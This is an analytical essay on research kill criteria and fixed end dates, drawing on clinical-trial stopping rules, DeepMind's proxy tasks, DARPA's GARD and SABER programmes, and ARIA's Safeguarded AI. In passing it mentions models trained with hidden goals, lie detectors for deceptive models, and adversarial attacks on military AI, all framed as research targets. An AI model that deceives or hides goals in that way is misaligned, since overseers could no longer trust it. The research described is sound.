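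Suppose the organisers expected a final score of 3, but the score halfway through is only 0.3. If they assume the remaining patients will respond as originally expected, conditional power is 36%. If they assume the current trend will continue, the expected final score falls to about 0.42 and conditional power to about 1%. With a stopping threshold of 20%, a common upper limit, the trial would continue under the first assumption and stop under the second.

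Ortega‐Villa and colleagues strongly prefer to calculate conditional power from the originally expected effect, because early trends are erratic. They consider a trial that would miss a real effect of the expected size 10% of the time if it ran to the end. If the organisers look at the data six times and stop whenever conditional power based on the current trend is below 20%, they will miss the effect 31% of the time. If they use the original expectation instead, they will miss a real effect of that size at most 12.5% of the time, however often they look.

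This mistake seems to have affected LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the drug nintedanib in lung cancer. By March 2011 the cancer had progressed or the patient had died in 346 cases, about half the number the trial needed. The monitoring board recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients because conditional power was 10% on the current trend, although it was 62% on the original expectation. The main analysis in 2012 nevertheless found a statistically significant benefit, with a 17% lower rate of progression or death among patients given nintedanib.

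Chance may not be the whole explanation, because the interim analysis used the investigators' judgments of whether a cancer had progressed, while the final analysis used those of central reviewers. A safety team takes a similar risk if it uses a quick internal score to decide whether to stop but would judge success by an outside test.

Treatments with modest benefits are especially easy to abandon too soon. Jitlal, Khan and colleagues (2011), in *Stopping clinical trials early for futility*, applied futility rules to ten cancer trials that had already finished. Halfway through, a rule based on the current trend could have stopped four of the five trials that found no benefit. But after only a quarter of the patients had enrolled, it could also have stopped all four trials that later found a moderate and worthwhile benefit.

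One remedy is to require worse results to stop a project early than to stop it late. The SHINE trial planned to compare intensive and standard blood sugar control in 1,400 stroke patients. After about 500 patients, its organisers would have considered stopping only if the two groups had nearly identical results (a p-value of at least 0.949). After about 1,100, a p-value of at least 0.293 was enough, and they stopped with 1,151 patients enrolled. A research director could likewise end a project in its third month only if the results were very bad, and require better results by the twelfth month for it to continue.

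A trial can also become unable to answer its question. In a trial of blood-clot prevention for COVID-19 outpatients, only five of the first 558 patients had any of the events the researchers were counting, so the organisers stopped it. Similarly, a team can't learn much about whether its lie detector works if its test models almost never lie, so it should stop running that test.

Sometimes a trial should continue even though the treatment looks bad. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues cite a class of heart drugs that doctors were already prescribing, and think only strong evidence could have persuaded those doctors that the drugs were harmful. If most of a field uses a safety method, a thorough negative result may be worth an extra six months for the same reason.

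Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, examined reports of 52 medical trials that had stopped for futility, and 58% of them gave no stopping rule set in advance. The team could calculate conditional power for 25 trials. It was below 15% in 23 of them assuming the current trend continued, but in only 8 assuming the effect originally expected. They also warn that trials stopped for futility tend to underestimate the treatment's effect, and that the disappointing results may discourage further tests of it.

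AI safety teams usually can't calculate conditional power, because they have few comparable data points and often change the method while testing it. They can still decide in advance when to review their results, how bad the results must be at each review for them to stop, and what to assume about the remaining work.

### Experiments on reducing escalation

A kill criterion is useful only if people follow it. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways to reduce escalation of commitment. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets that, if missed, would lead to a change of policy, and judging people by how they made the decision rather than how it turned out.

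The result is encouraging because minimum targets are close to kill criteria, but it needs confirmation. In the failed replication that FORRT records, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) did not find the effects of holding people accountable for their decision process or for the outcome, even when they made the accountability stronger. That weakens the case for judging people by their process, but the replication did not test minimum targets.

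Who sets the stopping rule may matter a great deal. In the experiments for *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, senior executives deciding whether to withdraw a failing new product showed a strong bias towards keeping it. Neither giving them better information nor having them commit at launch to their own stopping rules did much to reduce this bias. Committing them to a rule that someone else had specified worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still, but neither removed the bias completely.

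If this carries over to research, a team that writes its own kill criterion and then applies it will gain little. But the experiments involved products, not scientific methods, and researchers know better than outsiders what a fair test would be. A reasonable compromise is for the team to propose the measure and an outsider to set the threshold and decide whether to stop.

### Stopping projects in companies and public agencies

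Evidence from real organisations also suggests that formal checkpoints aren't enough. In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) studied the phone maker Sony Ericsson, where new products had to pass a series of checkpoints meant to limit early commitments. Early on, managers knew too little to show that a product's business case was wrong. By the time they had better information, they were focused on finishing the product and little inclined to update the case. When they did revise a case downwards, the extra attention seemed to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same patterns at a second company.

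Public funders can manage projects more actively. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses internal data from ARPA-E, a US agency that funds high-risk energy research and whose staff can end a project or change its budget and timeline. Staff often made such changes, particularly to timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects they had shortened or cut produced fewer short-term results than others that ended up a similar size. Staff may have correctly identified the weaker projects, but the cuts could also have disrupted the work.

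Rewards can also undermine a stopping criterion. *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* describes the problem in companies, where a bonus for success encourages managers to continue with a bad product, but a bonus for cancelling one makes success less attractive by comparison. Instead of paying a bonus for cancellation, a laboratory could promise researchers an equally good position if their project ends. This resembles making a bad outcome less threatening, which worked in Simonson and Staw's experiment, but it could also weaken the incentive to succeed.

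### Proxy tasks and two-week time boxes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted a less formal version of these ideas. It can't test its methods on future AI systems, so it judges progress towards a longer-term aim using a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models. For example, if the aim is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, the proxy task might be to train a current model to have a hidden goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it. The team rejects a proxy task if succeeding at it would not make the team believe it was closer to the aim.

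In a focused project, the team picks the task near the start. In one project, the researchers wanted to control what a model learns when they couldn't remove a misleading cue from its training data. Their task was to train a model on data in which every example contained the cue, and to stop it learning the cue without changing the data. Several ideas failed before they found one that worked. Testing ideas on the task showed them which to drop, so they did not have to abandon the problem.

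Exploratory projects start without a proxy task. The researchers set a time box, a fixed period in which to follow their curiosity, and aim to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. They pause at least every few days to ask what they have found. When the time box ends, they talk to someone outside the project if possible, and look for a task that would show whether their discovery is real. If they can't find one, the team recommends moving on. They may extend the time box once, for another fixed period.

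The limit on extensions matters because each retry gives an unsound method another chance to pass. In the earlier figures, an unsound method has a 20% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, one retry raises its chance of passing to 36%, and four retries raise it to 67%. One retry also raises a sound method's chance from 80% to 96%, so a second chance may be worth giving when sound methods are valuable. But a project with unlimited retries will almost certainly pass eventually, even if its method is unsound.

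A time box has a clear date but lacks some of the other parts of a kill criterion. The team looks for "signs of life", which is a loose threshold, and researchers may choose the proxy task after seeing their results, which makes it easier to find one that makes the discovery look good. This flexibility does little harm in a two-week exploration, but a project that will occupy five people for a year needs a stricter condition.

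The team's evidence for its approach is mostly its own experience with SAEs and later projects. For example, the team reports that studying the training transcripts of a new model, Gemini 3 Pro, was much less productive before it had a goal in mind. This account is plausible, since the team has tried both ways of working, but no one has compared similar groups with and without time boxes.

### When researchers optimise the proxy

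Researchers can improve a proxy score without getting closer to the goal behind it. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly states that it intends to lie. The detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people more carefully. A kill criterion makes the problem worse, because researchers whose project depends on the score have a stronger reason to raise it.

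One safeguard is to have outsiders run the test on data the developers haven't seen. SAE probes failed on unfamiliar prompts and published image defences failed under outside attack, which is good evidence that this exposes weak methods. The safeguard may not last, since developers learn from each outside test and can prepare for the next. Google DeepMind's team therefore recommends checking regularly whether the task still reflects the goal, and replacing it if it doesn't. To stop this becoming an excuse, a team could agree to replace a task only before seeing the next result.

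### Research with no early results

A strict stopping criterion would end some valuable research that produces no results for months or years. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* cites Manso's argument that strict termination rules suit incremental improvement of a known technology, while a search for something entirely new requires long horizons and tolerance of failure. Researchers supervised by a member of Anthropic's interpretability staff spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in a model's activations that seemed to represent its "assistant" character. A strict two-week limit might have ended that project. Google DeepMind's team accepts that groups with early access to new models and unusually good judgment can relax its rules.

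A funder could protect this kind of work by giving some of it a later deadline, or by judging it on what researchers have learned from it. For instance, a theoretical project might have six months to produce one prediction that a rival theory doesn't make, even if the result has no use yet. The Hughes investigators' slow but eventually strong results give some support for patience, though long funding was not their only advantage. There is no comparable evidence that judging early research on its predictions would pick the right projects. A laboratory would also have to limit how much of its work gets this protection, because researchers can describe almost any disappointing project as fundamental.

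### When leaders change the threshold

The person who set a threshold can usually lower it. Sometimes they should, such as when a bug has ruined the test or a new model has made the question obsolete. But a leader who wants to keep a project will find such reasons more convincing than they should. OpenAI's changing account of its 20% promise shows how easily a commitment can weaken when the company that made it also interprets it.

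The experiments with executives support giving the decision to someone who did not start the project, but they don't support making the rule absolute. Ciolino and colleagues advise monitoring boards to treat stopping rules as guidance and to consider the rest of the evidence, and SHINE's board could have overruled its own stopping rule. A laboratory could allow the same discretion but require anyone who overrides a criterion to record the reason and set a new date. It could also publish the original criterion so that outsiders would notice a change. These measures would plausibly make weak excuses rarer, though the experiments did not test them. However, if the criterion will be published, a team that fears public embarrassment may choose a threshold it is sure to meet.

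## Research programmes with a fixed end date

A time-limited programme ends on a set date, whatever its results, unless someone decides to continue it. A kill criterion, by contrast, stops a project if its results fall short. If the leaders of an open-ended programme can't agree about its future, or never discuss it, the work continues, whereas a time-limited programme would end. Its supporters therefore have to persuade someone to continue it, while critics of an open-ended programme have to persuade someone to stop it.

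Programmes, managers and funders can all have end dates, with different effects. When a programme expires, its teams lose their funding for that topic and have to argue for more. When a manager's term expires, the programme may continue under someone who didn't choose its methods. A funder that plans to spend everything by a certain year sets no limit on any one agenda. It could support the same laboratory until the money ran out, and then good and bad agendas would lose their funding together. After Good Ventures partially withdrew in 2024, grantees mostly looked for new donors rather than new topics, and grantees of a funder that closed would probably do the same.

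### The DARPA model

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, sets end dates for both its programmes and its managers' terms. Each manager stays only a few years, designs a programme around an ambitious goal, pays outside teams to pursue it, and can redirect them along the way. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) copied this approach. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), its programme directors typically serve three years, which can be extended by two. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive and a former DARPA manager, says there that a time limit "forces you to be decisive".

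Fisher's view comes from experience, but ARIA published it while recruiting new directors. The case for the model relies mostly on famous projects, such as the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. ARIA's preferred example is HACMS, a DARPA programme that Fisher led. It showed that software mathematically proven correct could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a piloted helicopter.

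Famous projects are poor evidence of whether end dates help. If an agency gives all 200 of its programmes temporary managers and end dates, and 5 become famous, anyone who studies those 5 will find both features in each, but the other 195 had them too. DARPA also gives its managers unusual freedom and a military customer for their results, so even a high success rate wouldn't show that the time limits were responsible. The evidence from ARPA-E doesn't settle the question because it doesn't compare temporary managers with permanent ones. A fair test would compare similar programmes with and without end dates, including those that never became famous.

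### GARD, a four-year programme on adversarial robustness

In February 2019 DARPA invited proposals for a programme to defend machine-learning systems against inputs designed to fool them. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) sets a length of 48 months, in one phase of 12 months and two of 18, with an assumed start date of 1 December 2019. On that schedule, GARD would have ended in late November 2023. In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down during the fiscal year ending that September. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for that year and nothing for the next. The programme therefore seems to have ended no more than about ten months after its planned end date.

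Seven months before the call, Gilmer and colleagues had raised doubts about small image perturbations, and DARPA shared some of these doubts. It noted that the leading defence worked only against changes measured in one way, and that the usual tests had little relevance to security. It planned at least one physical-world test in each phase. Teams had to defend systems that process sound or video as well as images, and no organisation could both design defences and build the software for testing them.

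DARPA also set numerical targets, based on two scores:

recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement = (M − P) / (B − P).

N is the system's accuracy without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack with no defence. M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence, and B with an existing one. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, the new defence restores it to 66%, and an existing defence restores it to 38%. Recovery is then 56/80 = 0.7, and improvement is 56/28 = 2. Image defences had to exceed both values in the second phase.

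By the third phase, DARPA wanted recovery above 0.95 and improvement above 3 for images and above 100 for sound and video. A defence can hardly restore more accuracy than the attack removed, so a team could exceed 100 only if the existing defence recovered less than 1% of the loss. Missing a target didn't automatically end a team's funding, because DARPA planned to consider other factors, such as computing costs, but it reserved the right to fund teams one phase at a time.

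Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, said in March 2024 that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses". The remarks DefenseScoop reported included no scores to compare with the targets. Robustness to small perturbations was still an open problem in 2025, so GARD evidently hadn't solved it in general.

GARD's tools are easier to confirm. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory, a platform for testing defences; a toolbox of attacks and defences; a dataset of physical patches that confuse object detectors; and training materials. Contributors included IBM, MITRE, Google Research and the University of Chicago. According to DARPA (2021), the toolbox began elsewhere and GARD's researchers developed it further.

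Some of the work continued after GARD. DARPA gave several tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. In 2023 Two Six Labs, which developed the Armory platform, copied it for a project for that office and then changed the copy radically. The original now carries a notice, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, that restricts it to GARD participants and directs everyone else to the new version.

The same DARPA office then started a related programme, which Bastian (2025) presented to potential bidders in March 2025 in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. DARPA doesn't call SABER a successor to GARD, but both concern attacks on AI systems. SABER's researchers are to build a team that attacks military AI in realistic conditions, focusing on ground and air vehicles that could be in use within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* says the security risks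 of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", partly because nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. By studying what an enemy could do to a working system, DARPA moved closer to the kind of research Gilmer and colleagues had recommended in 2018.

Nobody seems to have tracked what GARD's university researchers studied next, so the case can't show whether an end date makes people change topic. The end date did free up DARPA's money. Papers on small perturbations were still appearing in October 2026, more than two years after GARD wound down, because researchers could keep writing them without DARPA.

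### ARIA's original plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million programme Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that ordinary safety tests can never give much assurance. Testers can try only a limited number of questions, and a model that passes them all may still fail on the next one. Dalrymple wanted a mathematical guarantee of the form

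P(harm | C) ≤ p for every C in I,

where C is a set of starting conditions, I is the whole family of conditions that might plausibly occur, and p is the highest acceptable risk.

To get such a guarantee for an AI system that balances a power grid, for example, engineers and AI models would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of harm. People would review both. Developers would then train a controller to be easy to verify, and another AI model would search for a proof that the controller stays within the risk limit. A simple program would check the proof, and the controller could go into use only if the proof passed. Dalrymple called this a "gatekeeper". Nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof, since the checker would reject a false one. But a valid proof would be no help if the mathematical model left out something important about the real grid.

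The programme had three technical areas. The first would build the mathematical languages and software, the second would develop the machine learning, and the third would apply the results to problems such as electricity supply and clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would help persuade AI developers around the world to use their most powerful systems only behind such safeguards.

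ARIA planned a single £18 million award for the machine learning, about 31% of the programme's budget. The winner had to be a British non-profit, either new or existing. ARIA first offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to prepare proposals (ARIA, 2025). The main competition, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened on 25 June 2025 and was due to close on 1 October. Applicants had to write 30–50 pages and show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million. The winner would work from the start of 2026 until the programme ended in late 2027.

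### How ARIA abandoned the £18 million award

ARIA never made the award. Dalrymple discussed the decision in an interview ARIA published on 28 November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous 12 months, each leading AI model had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon be able to do much of what ARIA had planned to spend the £18 million teaching them.

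Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that they would more likely than not reject every applicant. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the idea in a call. Dalrymple said "it didn't occur to me" that ARIA could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. He had apparently expected to finish the competition even though it would probably produce no winner.

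The decision may have come well before the November announcement, since Dalrymple dated the conversation to shortly before applications closed. The lag is also hard to measure because the evidence built up over about a year, and ARIA opened the competition midway through. The call asked applicants to predict how far general progress in AI would improve their results. An earlier decision would have spared applicants some work and perhaps saved part of the £1 million.

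*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, confirms that ARIA moved the £18 million to its mathematical tools. ARIA now wants an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce software, hardware designs and scientific models, along with proofs that a computer can check. Ammann's second reason for the change of plan is that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society's systems more resilient.

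ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications such as power grids and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams already funded for those applications could finish their projects, and a few might get extensions. ARIA now takes proposals for provably secure software at any time and reviews them quarterly. Successful teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build.

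In April 2026 ARIA announced that Dalrymple had handed over to Ammann after almost three years and would stay on as an adviser. The award was cancelled before the handover, so the change of director can't explain the cancellation. Ammann had helped run the programme from the start and had taken part in the decision to cancel, so the handover didn't give ARIA an outsider's judgment. The programme is still due to end in late 2027.

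### What made the change possible

ARIA could move the £18 million because it hadn't promised the money to anyone. It had split the machine-learning work into a small award for writing proposals and a large one for research, and it stopped before awarding the large one. If the competition had opened six months earlier, ARIA might have had to take the money back from a new organisation that had just hired its staff.

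ARIA also used stages elsewhere in the programme. ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million for software tools, in projects lasting 27 to 30 months, and planned to decide after the first 12 months whether to continue. That gave ARIA a chance to stop work already under way, which is harder than cancelling a competition.

The executives' willingness mattered just as much, because the person running the programme hadn't realised stopping was an option. Only four people seem to have taken part, in two conversations. A large committee that had spent months designing the competition might have found it much harder to give up.

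The end date probably played a smaller role. The winner would have had only two years, so six months of recruiting would have taken a quarter of its time. With so little time, it mattered more that general-purpose models might soon do the same work, but Dalrymple attributed the decision to the pace of AI progress, not to the deadline.

No safety experiment had failed, either. ARIA still believed in mathematical guarantees and dropped a part of the plan that it expected AI companies to provide anyway. Such a change is easier for a programme's leaders to accept than evidence that their central idea doesn't work. The case is therefore good evidence that ARIA can respond quickly to outside events, but weak evidence about how it would respond to a decisive finding against its own approach.

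Progress since then has supported Dalrymple's forecast. Ammann cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. It will take longer to learn whether the toolkit was the best use of the money. Even a complete success would be one case, described mainly by the people who made the decision.

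### Planned and unplanned closure at Janelia

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute tried much longer terms at Janelia, its research campus near Washington, DC. In 2019 two of its leaders, Rubin and O'Shea, announced in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* that each new research area would last 15 years. They had noticed a "slow, steady drift" towards maintaining successful programmes and documenting individual achievements, at the expense of riskier work. They expected other funders to take up any area that succeeded, and thought Janelia should admit defeat if an area made no progress. They set the end date in advance because nobody could recognise the right moment to leave as it happened. They planned to run three areas at a time and replace one every five years.

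According to Janelia, a programme on the brain mechanisms of cognition began in 2019 and one on the physiology of cells in 2022. They were due to end in 2034 and 2037. But in June, McMurray (2026) reported in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* that Janelia would close both early. Janelia wanted to image the whole brain of a small transparent fish and develop AI tools to help interpret the data.

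Gerald Rubin called the existing researchers "first-rate" but said their programmes no longer met Janelia's standard of supporting work that wouldn't happen elsewhere. Neither programme had reached its end date, so the case shows that leaders can close a programme years early if they are willing to, but not whether scheduled closure works. If Janelia's leaders had been unwilling, the programmes could have continued for years before reaching the 15-year limit.

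Six to eight laboratories that study rodents have to wind down within about three years, and Janelia plans to give each researcher an extra $1 million for the transition. Other laboratories could stay if they changed their focus to fit the new projects.

Two scientists who have to leave told McMurray they felt betrayed. Janelia had encouraged long, risky projects on five-year renewable contracts, without tenure, and had barred its group leaders from outside funding. One of the two scientists said that four or five years was long enough to set up such experiments but "explicitly not enough to turn it into legible papers". The scientists had treated the 15-year term as a promise, while Janelia's leaders treated it as a plan they could change. Anyone who sets an end date could avoid this misunderstanding by saying whether the work may stop sooner, and what support people will get if it does.

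### The costs of stopping on schedule

A short programme frees resources sooner, but a larger share of its time goes to starting and finishing. Suppose a decisive finding is equally likely to arrive at any point in a programme, and nobody acts on it until the end date. Suppose also that researchers lose the equivalent of six months at the start learning the work and another six at the end looking for jobs.

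| Length of programme | Average wait after a decisive finding | Share of time lost to starting and finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 25% |
| 8 years | 4 years | 13% |
| 15 years | 7.5 years | 7% |

Even the four-year programme leaves an average wait of two years, which is a long time in AI safety. A programme can shorten the wait with reviews along the way, as GARD and ARIA did, but then researchers can't count on the full term. Good people may be reluctant to join, especially if they would have to leave a permanent job.

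Tools can also lose their maintainers when a programme ends. Armory survived because another part of the Pentagon wanted a version of it. ARIA had planned for the winner of the £18 million award to take over its toolkit in 2027, so cancelling the award also ended that plan. Ammann's revised plan lists the toolkit's maintenance and governance after the programme as an open question. Expertise is even harder to preserve, because people who know why an experiment failed may move to jobs where nobody asks them about it.

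A deadline can also favour work that will produce something to show in time. Dalrymple's reasons for moving towards software security included faster feedback and the need to have an effect sooner as AI advances. Both are sensible, but the same pressure could lead a programme to choose an easy demonstration over a harder, more important problem, or to publish a result before anyone has checked it properly.

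A funder can let a programme expire and then pay the same people to do much the same work under a new name. A programme's name doesn't reliably show whether the work has changed. SABER has a different name from GARD and a substantially different task, while Safeguarded AI kept its name after dropping its largest planned award. A better check is to have someone who didn't run the old programme compare the proposed successor with the strongest competing use of the money. ARIA could do this before the end of 2027 if Ammann or her colleagues propose to continue the work.
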